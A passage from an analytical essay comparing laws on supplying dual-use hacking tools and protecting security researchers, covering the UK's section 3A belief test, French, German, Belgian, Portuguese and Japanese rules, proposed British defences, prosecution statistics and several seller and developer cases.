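| A strong possibility (Bassam) | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Any criminal use is likely (Robertson) | Not guilty | Guilty |
| More criminal than legitimate use (Coaker) | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Only Coaker's test protects her either way, because 4,995 lawful users outnumber five criminals, but it fits the wording of the Act less well than the other tests do.

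The *Police and Justice Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006), which the government published with the Act, favour considering individual copies. If prosecutors charge someone over a quantity of articles, they must prove their case for one or more particular articles, not just that the supplier believed "a certain proportion" of them was likely to be misused. On that approach, our developer would not be guilty.

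The note works well for a box of 5,000 discs, each of which is clearly an article, but less well for a website with a single file. Section 3A also covers offering to supply an article, and the developer is offering the same file to everybody. A prosecutor could argue that this file is the article and that the developer is almost sure somebody will misuse it. The notes are not part of the Act, although judges can use them to interpret it.

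If the chance of misuse is judged for the program as a whole, a developer could also start out within the law and become a criminal because her program grew popular, even though her users were no less honest than before. For example, if each person has a 0.1% chance of misusing the program, the chance of at least one criminal user passes 50% at the 693rd download. By contrast, the prosecutors' guidance treats a large number of users as a sign that a tool is legitimate.

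The copy-by-copy approach also has a weakness, because it can clear a seller who expects many of his buyers to commit crimes. Suppose a man sells an intrusion program to 100 people on a forum and thinks each has a 40% chance of using it for a break-in. He expects 40 criminal users, far more than the developer does. But he doesn't believe any particular copy is more likely than not to be misused, so on the Home Office's explanation he is not guilty of the second offence. Bassam's "strong possibility" might well cover him. The choice between 50% and a strong possibility could therefore decide the seller's case, although it makes no difference to the developer.

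Clayton warned in 2006 that a 50% threshold would require "a trial within a trial" about how likely misuse was. The figures in this example are invented, and a real developer would rarely have such data. She might know how many times people had downloaded her program, but not what they did with it. The 2021 textbook still described "likely" as a possible source of difficulty and cited no case that had settled it. Prosecutors have nevertheless obtained convictions under section 3A.

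### Intent, knowledge, belief and recklessness

Parliament considered at least three mental elements for section 3A and used a fourth, recklessness, for the same Act's offence of impairing a computer. Each would produce a different tool offence.

| Mental element | Whom it catches | Whom it misses | What the prosecution needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | A seller who advertises a program for spying on strangers | A seller who wants the money and does not care what buyers do | Advertisements, messages or proof that he helped the attackers |
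| Knowledge | A seller whose customer has told him about a planned break-in | A seller who has had strong hints but no confirmation | Proof that he was told, or that he deliberately avoided finding out |
| Belief that criminal use is likely | A seller whose customers keep asking how to avoid arrest | A supplier who sincerely trusts the users or never thinks about them | Evidence of what he thought of his customers, and a settled meaning of "likely" |
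| Recklessness | Someone who posts an exploit for an unfixed flaw for fun, aware that thieves may use it | Someone unaware of the risk, or with a good enough reason to take it | Proof that he saw the risk, and an argument that taking it was unreasonable |

An intent requirement protects the makers of dual-use tools best, which is why the Budapest Convention includes one. That protection is weaker in English law than it sounds, because courts in murder cases have allowed juries to find intention where the accused knew that a result was virtually certain, even if they did not want it. A prosecutor might argue that a 99.3% chance is virtually certain. The argument seems weak when the developer has no particular crime or criminal in mind, but a drafter could rule it out by requiring that criminal use be the supplier's purpose.

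Knowledge is an awkward test for a tool offence because the crime usually happens after the tool is supplied. A supplier can know what a customer has said, but can hardly know what 5,000 strangers will do. In discussing unauthorised access, the textbook argues that wilful blindness should count as knowledge, so a supplier who deliberately asks no questions might still be liable. That would help against a dealer with a few regular customers, but would do little against someone who publishes a tool to the world, because they have nobody to question.

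Belief fills some of those gaps, and MacEwan concluded that the government wanted suppliers to think carefully about whom they might sell to. But the test can favour suppliers who give misuse no thought. A developer who studies how criminals use her program, perhaps to make it safer, may come to believe that misuse is likely, while a developer who never considers the question has no such belief. When the Act passed, the security company Sophos told Pinsent Masons that it would not change its procedures, because it did not believe that information it supplied was likely to be used for an offence. Under the Act, the absence of that belief was a complete answer, even if Sophos was wrong about its readers.

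Recklessness is in one way the harshest of the four options for researchers. Under English criminal law, a person is generally reckless if they were aware of a risk and it was unreasonable, in the circumstances they knew of, to take it. Anyone who publishes security tools is aware that criminals might use them, so prosecutors could easily prove awareness against almost the whole profession.

But the second half lets the defence raise the tool's benefits. Our developer could argue that helping 4,995 people find weak passwords justified the risk from five thieves, especially if the thieves could easily get a similar program elsewhere. The belief test does not allow that argument. If the article is the whole program, she might be convicted under the belief test, because she believed misuse was likely, but acquitted under a recklessness test. The drawback of the recklessness test is that she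 would not find out whether a jury agreed with her until after she had published the tool.

Most German scholars read section 202c as requiring conditional intent, which is another low threshold. The "reason to know" standard in the American export exception is even stricter on exporters, because it can disqualify one who never noticed the warning signs. All four British options, by contrast, depend on the accused's actual state of mind.

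*Reforming the UK's Computer Misuse Act*, by the security company Rapid7, proposed keeping the belief test but narrowing what it applies to. An article would be exempt from the second offence if it can be used legitimately, its creator or supplier intends legitimate use, and it is widely available. Articles developed or supplied solely for computer misuse would not be exempt. Our developer would then be safe on any reading of "likely", and being free would help the tools that Clayton worried about meet the availability condition. The first offence would still cover anyone who supplied a tool intending it to be used in a crime.

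The proposal would work less well for a researcher who shares an unpublished exploit with three colleagues, because her tool is not widely available. She would have to rely on her belief that they were honest. The proposal would also exempt a supplier who wanted to help defenders but was sure that most downloads were going to thieves. Parliament added the belief test to reach some suppliers who do not intend any crime, so it would have to decide whether this supplier is one of them.

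## Protecting security researchers through exemptions, defences and prosecution policies

Section 3A contains no written exemption for security work, and neither does section 1 of the same British Act, which makes unauthorised access an offence. Lawmakers can protect researchers in several ways, which differ in who has to prove what and in whether they cover people who supply tools or only people who access systems.

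Suppose a researcher notices that a hospital's booking website includes a patient number in its web address. Without asking the hospital, she changes one digit and sees a stranger's appointment. She then writes a short program that checks other hospitals' sites for the same flaw, and publishes it for their IT staff. A law may excuse her for accessing the appointment but not for supplying the program, or the reverse.

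The table starts with the device that leaves her least to prove.

| Device | Example | Who has to prove what | Does it cover supplying tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element of the offence | "Without right" in the Budapest Convention | The prosecution proves that she had no right | Yes |
| Legitimate reason | Article 323-3-1 of the French Criminal Code | Formally the prosecution, though a court will expect her to explain herself | Yes, but it does not cover access |
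| Defence without a reverse burden | Section 118 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 | She produces some evidence, and the prosecution must then disprove the defence | Only if the law applies it to the tool offence |
| Defence with a reverse burden | Amendment 360 to Britain's Crime and Policing Bill | She proves that the defence probably applies | No |
| Conditional safe harbour | Belgium and Portugal | She needs records showing that she met the conditions | Hardly |
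| Accreditation | The reported British draft | She shows that she holds the right qualification | Apparently not |
| Prosecution policy | US Justice Department, 2022 | Nobody proves anything, because prosecutors decide whether to charge her | No |

### Elements and legitimate reasons

If an offence is committed only when someone acts without a right to do so, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant had no such right. The Budapest Convention defines its tool offence this way, and Article 6(2) adds that authorised testing is not criminal.

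This is the most favourable burden of proof a researcher can have, but it helps her only if she had a legal right to do what she did. A contract tester gets that right from the client. The hospital researcher has nobody's permission, so under section 1 the prosecution would only have to prove that her access was unauthorised and that she knew it, however good her motives. The German draft of 2024 was meant to solve this problem by providing that certain good-faith access is not unauthorised.

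In French law, liability depends instead on a person's reason for handling the program. Article 323-3-1 punishes anyone who imports, possesses, offers, transfers or makes available a program designed or specially adapted for computer crime "without legitimate reason, in particular research or computer security". The maximum penalty is the same as for the computer crime itself, so a court can punish a supplier as severely as an intruder.

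The original article, from 2004, referred to a legitimate reason without mentioning research. In 2009 France's highest criminal court, the Cour de cassation, upheld the conviction of a security consultant who had published exploit code on his company's website. He said he wanted to inform people. The judges said his expertise meant he knew some readers might use the material for hacking, and they did not accept informing the public as a legitimate reason. Parliament added research and computer security as examples of legitimate reasons in December 2013.

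The amended article gives the hospital researcher a good argument for publishing her program, although a court could still apply the 2009 reasoning to someone who offers a tool to the public. The article does not cover her access to the website. France has had a more limited arrangement for that since 2016. If a researcher acting in good faith reports a flaw only to ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, the agency does not have to tell prosecutors and keeps her name confidential. The hospital, however, can still complain to the police.

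### Defences and the burden of proof

A researcher who relies on a statutory defence admits that she accessed the system without permission but argues that the law should acquit her anyway. According to Hansard, under Amendment 360, which the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones moved in January 2026, the accused would have had "to prove" either that their actions were necessary to detect or prevent crime or that they were justified as being in the public interest. In English law, a defendant who has to prove something must normally show that it is more likely than not. The amendment applied to section 1 and to section 3, which covers impairing a computer, but not to section 3A.

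Parliament already has a model that places a lighter burden on the accused. For certain terrorism offences, including possessing information useful to a terrorist, section 118 of the Terrorism Act 2000 requires the accused only to produce enough evidence to raise the defence, which the prosecution must then disprove beyond reasonable doubt.

The difference matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 40% chance that the accused was a genuine researcher. It should convict under Amendment 360, because 40% is less than half, but acquit under the terrorism model, because a 40% chance of innocence is a reasonable doubt. An honest amateur who kept no notes and a criminal with a plausible story could both leave a jury at 40%. Both should then get the same verdict under either rule, so the drafter has to decide whether wrongly convicting the amateur is worse than wrongly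 acquitting the criminal.

Other British bills have tried to avoid judging the public interest. In 2022 Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer, proposed a defence for ethical hackers. According to Parallel Parliament's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Bill Debate* (2022), one of its grounds concerned whether the system's owner would have consented to the test if they had known the circumstances, including the reasons for it. The question seems sensible for the hospital, which presumably wants to know that strangers can read its appointments. It is harder to answer for a company like Modern Solution, which filed a criminal complaint against the German consultant who exposed its flaw.

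### Safe harbours in Belgium and Portugal

Belgium introduced a conditional safe harbour in February 2023. A researcher who looks for flaws without permission does not commit a hacking offence if she:

- has no fraudulent intent or intent to cause harm;
- reports the flaw promptly to the organisation responsible for the system and to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the national agency;
- does no more than is necessary and proportionate to verify the flaw;
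- does not publish information about it without the agency's agreement.

Under a 2024 law that implemented the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, a researcher has 24 hours from finding a potential flaw to send a short notification, and 72 hours to send a full one.

The hospital researcher would be allowed to change the digit in the web address, because she needs to do that to check whether the flaw is real. She would not be allowed to download the whole appointments list to make a stronger impression. Belgium's hacking offences include a tool offence, so the safe harbour seems to cover a program she writes to verify the flaw. But she would lose her protection if she published the program without the agency's agreement, because that would also reveal how to exploit the flaw.

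Portugal adopted a similar but more detailed rule in December 2025, as part of its NIS2 legislation. The researcher must report the flaw immediately, must not disrupt the service or alter data, and must delete whatever she obtained within ten days of the fix. The decree also rules out techniques such as phishing, stealing passwords, installing malware and flooding a system with traffic. She may receive her normal professional pay but no other financial benefit, so she should not ask the hospital for a reward. These conditions are written for someone who looks for flaws, so a person who only supplies a program would struggle to meet them.

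These laws are conditional, but a careful researcher may find them more predictable than the protections higher in the table, because she can check the date of her report without having to predict how a jury would judge the public interest. However, she can lose all protection through a harmless mistake, such as sending the report on the third day.

### Accreditation and prosecution policies

A government can also accredit security testers in advance. Singapore has required businesses that sell penetration testing to hold a licence since 2022, although the licence does not allow them to enter a system without the owner's consent. Accreditation makes a defence easy to apply, because a police officer can look up a name on a register. But it is weak evidence of what a person did in a particular case, and it excludes people who are good at finding flaws but have no certificate.

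Since May 2022, the US Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors to decline cases under the main computer crime statute if the evidence shows that the accused intended, and carried out, good-faith security research. This changed the department's charging policy but not the law. The policy's definition of such research closely follows the one in the copyright exemption for security research. The person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to make that kind of computer or its users safer. The department said when announcing the policy that claiming to do research was "not a free pass", and looking for flaws in order to extort the owner does not count.

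The hospital researcher would probably benefit, and she might never have to go to court. But she could not ask a judge to enforce the policy if a prosecutor ignored it, and a later administration could withdraw it without asking Congress. The policy also does not bind state prosecutors or stop the hospital from suing her. It concerns access, so it gives no protection against the copyright law's ban on circumvention tools.

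Britain already relies on something similar in practice. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* describes a researcher who accessed a criminal's network during an investigation and raised concerns about it with a senior police officer. The officer said not to worry because the Crown Prosecution Service would take the public interest into account. Researchers and industry groups told the news site that nobody could run a business, get professional insurance or instruct colleagues based on such an assurance.

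### How Britain came to propose a defence

Campaigners had been asking for a change for years. The CyberUp Campaign, a coalition of security companies and their supporters, proposed a defence that would have courts consider whether the likely benefits outweighed the harm, and whether the person took reasonable steps to limit the risk, honestly intended to improve security, and was competent. The campaign's survey of the profession provides evidence on how far the Act deters research.

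While in opposition, Labour supported an amendment to add a public-interest defence, according to The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul*, but it did not pass. After Labour came to power, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, tried to add a defence to the Data (Use and Access) Bill. CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News* records that his amendment was withdrawn in January 2025. According to written evidence published by UK Parliament on another bill that year, it was inconsistent for that bill to give people accused under several of its new offences a public-interest defence while the Computer Misuse Act still had none for security professionals.

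The government changed its position in December 2025. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said in his *Keynote address to FT Cyber Resilience Summit 2025* (2025) that the government was "looking at a legal change" to create a statutory defence for researchers who "spot and share vulnerabilities". The defence would protect them from prosecution if they met "certain safeguards". Ministers had previously rejected the idea as a loophole, according to The Stack's report on the speech, *We'll protect security researchers against ancient cyber laws, UK minister says* (de Wet, 2025).

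Jarvis somewhat overstated the protection a defence gives, since it can prevent a conviction but not a police search. For a freelancer, having her computers seized for a year may be worse than a fine.

Ministers then declined to put the defence into the bills already before Parliament. In the January debate on Amendment 360, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson acknowledged that the Act had been under review since 2021 and said he could not give a date for legislation. Clement-Jones withdrew the amendment. In February the minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs that the government had made significant progress on "a limited defence" to the section 1 offence, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026). He rejected a defence confined to essential services and their suppliers, because a workable one would have to apply across the economy.

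The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's legislative programme, placed reform of the Computer Misuse Act in the National Security Bill. According to the briefing notes quoted in CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*, the bill would "unlock the power of cyber security professionals". The campaign called the announcement a turning point, but said the test would be whether the bill contained a clear defence covering vulnerability research and threat intelligence (the study of attackers and their systems).

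No bill had appeared by late November. The Record had expected the government to introduce it in 2026, but Martin (2026), in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, reported on 26 November that it was now expected the following year. The National Security (State Threats) Bill, which Morning Star's *Corbyn warns of new Labour threat to freedoms* covered in June, is a different bill. In July, Clement-Jones had tabled another amendment, this time to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment, as set out in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would only require the government to review, within a year, the case for a section 1 defence and the safeguards it should contain. Peers from several parties also pressed for reform that month, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call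 for CMA reform*, and the government again pointed to the National Security Bill.

### What the reported draft would protect

Most of what is known about the government's plan comes from people whom officials briefed in the spring. They told The Record that the defence would cover only the scanning of internet-connected systems. The researcher would have to carry out the test personally and stop as soon as she identified a vulnerability. She would also have to be a British national accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, which awards chartered status to security professionals.

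Officials said that about 300 people had this accreditation. The government puts the sector's skilled workforce at nearly 70,000, so the defence would be open to about 0.4% of it. That share might rise if the defence led more people to apply for accreditation. But foreign nationals could not qualify, and hobbyists, academics and people who earn rewards for reporting bugs may have little reason to pay for a professional title. Critics told the news site that the requirement was a "pay to play" model.

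The duty to stop is arguably the bigger problem, since it would apply even to the 300. When the hospital researcher sees the patient number in the web address, she suspects a flaw. Changing a digit would confirm it, but would also go beyond scanning. If she stops and writes to the hospital, its IT department may well ask for proof before paying for a repair, as system owners routinely do. Belgian law would let her obtain that proof. Even the Aachen court in the Modern Solution case would have let the consultant look long enough to learn that the hole existed.

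Scanning is also the activity that least needs legal protection, because commercial services such as Shodan and Censys, which index internet-connected devices, already scan continuously from outside British jurisdiction. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, praised officials for consulting researchers but said protection tied to professional status would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

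Some sources suspected that officials had designed the reform mainly to deal with the government's own legal exposure. In meetings, the government had acknowledged that the Act constrained the police and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC replied that its activities comply with the law, and declined to say how many of its staff had chartered status. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal, so the final bill may be broader.

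### A criminal who claims to be a researcher

The government apparently worries that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover, especially if it extended to entering attackers' systems to study them. The industry responds, according to The Record, that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States all have less restrictive frameworks and that none has reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals. In the January debate (*Amendment 360*), Holmes also listed Germany, France, Belgium and the United States as countries with a more suitable regime.

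The comparison proves less than its supporters suggest. A German court convicted the consultant in the Modern Solution case, and Germany's reform bill never passed. The American protection is a charging policy, and the Belgian one requires a report within a day. Experience in these countries may show that narrow protections do not hinder prosecutors, but it does not show what would happen if any defendant could ask a jury to decide whether a break-in was in the public interest.

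Audrey Guinchard, a legal scholar at the University of Essex, called for such a defence in a 2018 article, *The Computer Misuse Act 1990 to support vulnerability research?*. She argued that independent researchers help to fight cybercrime when they find flaws and tell vendors in time to fix them, yet the Act exposes them to prosecution if the vendor has not authorised the work. Her defence would let accused researchers show that, unlike criminal hackers, they had acted proportionately and in the public interest. She drew partly on exemptions proposed before Parliament passed the Act in 1990.

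Guinchard's defence would not help a man who breaks into a shop's customer database, copies 50,000 records and demands money to delete them, even if he tells the police that he was doing research. He would not need 50,000 records to prove that the database was open, and the demand would be strong evidence of his motive. Requiring the prosecution to disprove the defence would make little difference, because prosecutors could use his own messages to do so.

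Now suppose that police arrest him three days after the break-in, when he has looked at 20 records and told nobody. He writes a blog about security and says that he was about to report the flaw. He may be lying, but nothing he did was clearly disproportionate. A jury might think there is a 40% chance that he is telling the truth. It would then convict him if he had to prove a public-interest defence, but acquit him if the prosecution had to disprove it.

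Belgian law would convict him for the simpler reason that he missed the reporting deadline. A deadline seems to address the government's worry better than the accreditation rule does, because genuine researchers can easily send an email within 24 hours, while a thief who sends one warns the victim and identifies himself. But the deadline would punish a few honest people who delayed, and a thief could still take what he wanted and then send a report to protect himself. Prosecutors would then have to rely on the proportionality condition to convict him. A drafter could combine Guinchard's two requirements with a reporting deadline, and perhaps let a court excuse a report that was late for good reason.

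The deadline works less well for threat intelligence. Someone who enters a ransomware gang's server to find out whom it plans to attack cannot sensibly notify the gang. The law could require a report to the NCSC or the police instead, but the defence British ministers have described so far is for people who find and share vulnerabilities.

### Tool suppliers and automated testing

None of these British proposals appears to change section 3A. Narayan spoke only of section 1, and the reported draft concerns scanning. The opposition's new clause in February would have made the government consider a defence, but it defined ethical research as work whose findings the researcher keeps secure and shares only with those responsible for the system, which excludes publishing them.

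A defence to section 1 might still help some suppliers indirectly, much as the German Justice Ministry argued about section 202c. If an accredited tester's scan is not an offence, a programmer who writes a scanner solely for that tester does not intend anyone to commit one. But the hospital researcher published her program openly, and she may believe that thieves are likely to use it too. The section 1 defence would not cover the thieves, so their use would still be an offence and she would still believe it likely. To protect her, Parliament would need to create a separate defence for supply, perhaps modelled on the French wording. It has already provided for testing in its new law on AI image models.

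The rule that accredited researchers must test personally would also stop senior professionals from directing junior staff, which is how much of the industry works. According to The Record, the proposals do not address AI agents. A tester who instructs an agent to examine 200 hospital websites overnight may not count as testing personally. An agent may also find a flaw and confirm it within seconds, so a duty to stop at once would have to be programmed in beforehand. A critic of the current law told Computer Weekly in May 2026 that attackers were already using AI to find unknown flaws faster than human teams could assess them, and that defenders needed legal certainty to use the same methods.

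The government itself plans to use AI to find vulnerabilities. Its autumn budget set aside £70 million for an AI-powered centre for this work at the NCSC, as Martin reported, and £60 million for the first phase of a system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses in government and critical networks. A private researcher who ran similar agents against systems without permission would have no clear protection under the draft.

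*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), published by the researchers' advocacy group Disclose.io, examined ten American state bills on advanced AI and found that none of them included a safe harbour for AI-assisted security research. The bills regulate developers rather than researchers, but one from Michigan lists a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model" among the critical risks that large developers must plan for. A developer that cannot tell a researcher's scan from the start of an attack has a reason to block both, even where no prosecutor would charge the researcher.

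## How the offences have been enforced

The British proposals to protect researchers would leave section 3A unchanged, so people who supply security tools would still depend on how police and prosecutors use it. Official figures suggest that section 3A is rarely the main charge.

### What the British figures count

*The Computer Misuse Act and Hackers* (Crawford, 2021) reported that 384 people were prosecuted under the Act between 2008 and 2018, and that 303 of them were convicted. The Register's *Guilty of hacking in the UK?* (2019), which also used government data, counted 422 prosecutions. Both totals cover every offence in the Act, and some of the cases had little to do with hacking. One defendant was a former Harrods IT worker who took his work laptop to a computer shop to have it removed from the company's network. Another was a Santander clerk who sent customers' details to her boyfriend.

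In 2020, 33 of the 45 prosecutions under the Computer Misuse Act were for unauthorised access, according to Vumetric's *UK Computer Misuse Act convictions declined last year despite pandemic explosion* (2021). The other 12 covered all remaining offences, including denial-of-service attacks, so roughly 12 at most were for the tool offence in section 3A. The conviction rate across the whole Act was 95%.

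The ceiling applies only where the tool offence was the main charge. According to Parallel Parliament, when an MP asked about malware cases, the Ministry of Justice pointed to a data tool that lists cases by "principal offence". Each defendant appears once, generally under the most serious charge. Section 3, on impairing a computer, has a much higher maximum sentence than section 3A, so someone who sells an attack program and also uses it will normally appear under section 3.

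According to the Crown Prosecution Service, Lewys Martin pleaded guilty to offences under sections 1, 2, 3 and 3A after attacks on the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities and Kent Police. He received two years in total. A count of defendants by principal offence would probably not show the tool charge under section 3A.

Counting charges instead of people gives much larger numbers. In the five years to March 2025, magistrates' courts in England and Wales held first hearings on 992 charges under the Act, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2025). The first year had 185 charges, about four times the number of prosecutions in the calendar year 2020. The periods don't match exactly, but the gap suggests that defendants often face several charges at once. Prosecutors hold no data on how the 992 charges ended.

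Some tool suppliers never face a charge under the Act. When computer misuse is part of another crime, such as blackmail, prosecutors normally charge only the other crime, according to *Computer Misuse Act prosecutions*, the Crown Prosecution Service's reply to a freedom of information request. Crawford gives the example of five fraudsters who used malware to steal email passwords and faced charges of conspiracy to commit fraud and conspiracy to convert criminal property.

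Prosecutors can also use section 7 of the Fraud Act 2006, which punishes making or supplying articles for use in fraud with up to ten years in prison, five times the maximum under section 3A. Someone who sells fake bank login pages is therefore more likely to be charged under section 7. A low count for section 3A doesn't mean that Britain ignores people who make criminal software. The Ministry of Justice says it could identify the malware cases only by searching court records by hand.

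### What the German figures count

German courts decided criminal cases against 815,199 people in 2021. Only 2,893 of them were in the group of offences that includes section 202c, according to the Statistische Bibliothek, an online archive of German government statistics. That group also includes unpaid child maintenance and secret recordings of private conversations, so the tool offence probably accounts for a small part of that number. The 2,893 also include people the courts acquitted.

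Even this loose upper bound may exclude some cases. Data alteration and computer sabotage belong to a different statistical group, and a court could use that group to record someone who sold a sabotage program.

### Four sellers who pleaded guilty

The best-known British and American cases involved people who ran businesses selling attack tools or ways to hide malware.

| Seller and product | Pleaded guilty to | Sentence |
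|---|---|---|
| Adam Mudd, Titanium Stresser (UK) | Impairing computers, supplying an article for computer misuse, concealing criminal property | Two years' detention, reduced to 21 months on appeal |
| Goncalo Esteves, Cryptex and reFUD.me (UK) | Two computer misuse offences over the tools, money laundering | Two years in prison |
| Taylor Huddleston, NanoCore (US) | Aiding and abetting computer intrusions | 33 months in prison |
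| Colton Grubbs, LuminosityLink (US) | Conspiracy to access computers unlawfully, conspiracy to launder money, removing property to prevent its seizure | 30 months in prison |

Mudd was between 16 and 18 when he committed his offences. He carried out hundreds of attacks himself, including some on the college where he was studying. Customers also paid him a six-figure sum to attack other people's machines, although a "stresser" supposedly serves the real need to test how much traffic one's own server can handle.

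An official record can easily omit a tool charge, as his case shows. The Crown Prosecution Service's summary lists his computer misuse pleas under sections 1 and 3, but press reports of his sentencing also listed a count of making or supplying an article for use in computer misuse, the section 3A offence. The Crown Prosecution Service may have confused the tool charge with the crimes the tool was for.

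Esteves sold "crypters", programs that disguise a file so that antivirus software does not recognise it. His website, reFUD.me (FUD is hackers' shorthand for "fully undetectable"), let customers check whether the disguise had worked. Honest developers sometimes scramble their code to deter copying, and may want to check whether antivirus products will block it by mistake. But Esteves advertised on Hack Forums, a website popular with novice hackers, promised that files would stay undetectable, and gave customers technical support through a dedicated Skype account.

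Huddleston's NanoCore was a remote-access program that could steal passwords and secretly switch on a victim's webcam. He also advertised on Hack Forums. Before pleading guilty, he told a journalist that he had written it for schools, parents and IT departments with small budgets, and that he used his licensing system to disable the copies of customers he caught hacking. Disabling those copies could be a sign of good faith, but it also shows that he knew what some buyers were doing. In pleading guilty, he accepted that he had intentionally helped such people.

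Grubbs publicly described LuminosityLink as a tool for system administrators. He sold it for $39.99 to more than 6,000 customers and helped them use it. He advertised that it could install itself without notifying the computer's user, record keystrokes and keep antivirus software from removing it. An administrator may need to control an employee's computer remotely, but has little need to defeat antivirus software that the IT department installed. When Grubbs learned that the FBI was about to search his flat, he asked his roommate to hide his laptop in a car.

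Neither American was charged with a tool offence, because federal law has no general ban on hacking software. Aiding and abetting normally requires that someone committed or attempted the crime, and conspiracy requires an agreement with another person to commit it. American prosecutors therefore needed evidence about the customers, whereas an offer to sell can be enough under section 3A.

Even so, both Americans were sentenced to more than the two-year maximum under section 3A. Conspiracy and aiding laws may be enough to punish the worst sellers if investigators can connect them to customers who broke into computers. A separate tool offence would mainly help prosecute sellers whose customers or victims investigators cannot trace.

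Since all four men pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether an advertisement or a feature proved criminal intent. The cases show what evidence persuades a seller to plead guilty, but not how a court would treat someone who sells a useful program on a public website and has some customers who misuse it.

### Two acquittals in Japan

Japanese courts have decided contested cases on this question. Isamu Kaneko, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, released a free file-sharing program called Winny in 2002. Many people used it to copy films, music and games illegally. Police arrested him in 2004, and in 2006 the Kyoto District Court convicted him of aiding copyright infringement and fined him 1.5 million yen. Like Huddleston, he was charged with aiding rather than with a tool offence.

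The Osaka High Court acquitted him in 2009. It held that a developer was liable only if he had encouraged people to use the program solely or mainly for infringement. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in December 2011 but rejected that test as too narrow. It described two situations in which someone who supplies a dual-use program can be guilty of aiding:

1. A specific infringement is about to happen, and the supplier knows this and accepts it.
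2. It is highly likely that more than an exceptional few of the people who get the program will use it for infringement, and the supplier knows this and accepts it.

In both situations, someone must then actually commit the infringement.

The court found that Winny met the objective part of the second test. By one estimate, about 40% of the files on the network were copyrighted works shared without permission. But prosecutors had not proved that Kaneko recognised how widespread infringement was likely to be, and he had repeatedly told users not to share such files. One of the five judges dissented because he thought Kaneko had understood the risk well enough.

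The Supreme Court's test handles large audiences better than the word "likely" in section 3A. The developer whose password cracker attracts 5,000 downloads and five criminal users would be safe, because one user in a thousand is surely exceptional, even though she is almost certain that somebody will misuse the program. The man who sells an intrusion program to 100 people and expects 40 of them to use it for break-ins would have much more difficulty. But "exceptional" has no fixed percentage, and a developer who studies her users carefully could again be worse off than one who does not.

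The second case did concern a tool offence. In 2011 Japan made it a crime to create, supply, obtain or store a program without good reason if it is for use on other people's computers and gives them "improper" commands that go against their users' intentions. In 2017 a web designer added a script called Coinhive to his music website without telling visitors. The script used visitors' computers to generate cryptocurrency, and part of the proceeds went to the website's operator.

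Prosecutors charged him with storing such a program. He rejected a summary fine of 100,000 yen and went to trial. The Yokohama District Court acquitted him in 2019, but the Tokyo High Court convicted him in 2020, partly because visitors had no chance to refuse and got nothing in return.

In January 2022 the Supreme Court unanimously acquitted him. It agreed that the script ran against visitors' intentions, since they did not know about it, but held that it was not "improper". The script used slightly more electricity and processing power, too little for visitors to notice, and the judges compared it to online advertising, which also runs code on visitors' computers and helps to pay for websites. The "improper" requirement therefore narrows the offence, as the purpose test does in German law, but it depends on how much harm a program does and whether society accepts that kind of program.

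Both men won, but Kaneko spent seven and a half years fighting the case and died in 2013, less than two years after his final acquittal. Police elsewhere in Japan were also investigating website operators over Coinhive. In March 2019 police in Hyogo used the same group of offences against a 13-year-old girl and two men who had posted links to a prank page that displayed a pop-up message in an endless loop. Prosecutors decided not to charge the men.

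### Why legitimate developers rarely face charges

One explanation for the lack of British and German prosecutions is that the laws are well targeted. The four sellers fit this explanation, since each left evidence of criminal intent that an ordinary developer would not leave.

German prosecutors have also declined to pursue two legitimate suppliers. One was the federal security agency, after a complaint over a password cracker. The other was the editor of the computing magazine *iX*, who reported himself in 2008 for distributing security tools on a disc. These cases are probably the best evidence that section 202c is well targeted, because prosecutors had to decide whether to pursue someone honest. But a federal agency and a magazine editor are easy to recognise as legitimate, so the cases are weaker evidence of how prosecutors would treat a teenager who publishes a similar program under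 a pseudonym.

The other explanation is that honest developers are safe because prosecutors seldom charge anyone with these offences. The British figures fit this explanation well. If prosecutors bring at most a dozen cases a year in which a tool offence is the main charge, most people who publish security software would never hear from the police, even under a law that made all of them criminals.

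Crawford's history of the original 1990 Act offers some support. He argues that Parliament passed it partly as a public statement against hackers, when businesses had given the Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reforms, almost no specific evidence of harm. Section 3A, added 16 years later, had a clearer target, but politicians may also have valued it partly for the message it sent.

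Germany's offence isn't entirely dormant. In *Hackerparagraph § 202c StGB // Reality Check*, a talk for a hackers' congress, the defence lawyer Kerner promised an example from practice to show what was really happening. The Justice Ministry wrote in its 2024 draft bill that section 202c would no longer pose any criminal risk to security research once the bill's changes to the access offences took effect. That seems to imply that some risk existed without the changes, and the bill never passed.

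The two explanations probably apply to different parts of the law. Section 202c has had a fairly narrow meaning since the Constitutional Court's 2009 decision, and the refused complaints are consistent with that meaning. The part of section 3A that requires only a belief that misuse is likely seems to depend more on prosecutors' restraint. This part worried researchers most, but neither Mudd's case nor Esteves's shows how prosecutors would apply it to an honest supplier, because both defendants could have been guilty on the basis that they intended criminal use.

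Better figures could help to distinguish between the explanations. The most useful would show how many legitimate developers police investigated and then left alone, and why. Nobody publishes that, but the Crown Prosecution Service records which section of the Act each charge comes under. Publishing those figures regularly, with the belief offence counted separately from the other two, would at least show whether anyone is charged with it.

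### People who cannot count on restraint

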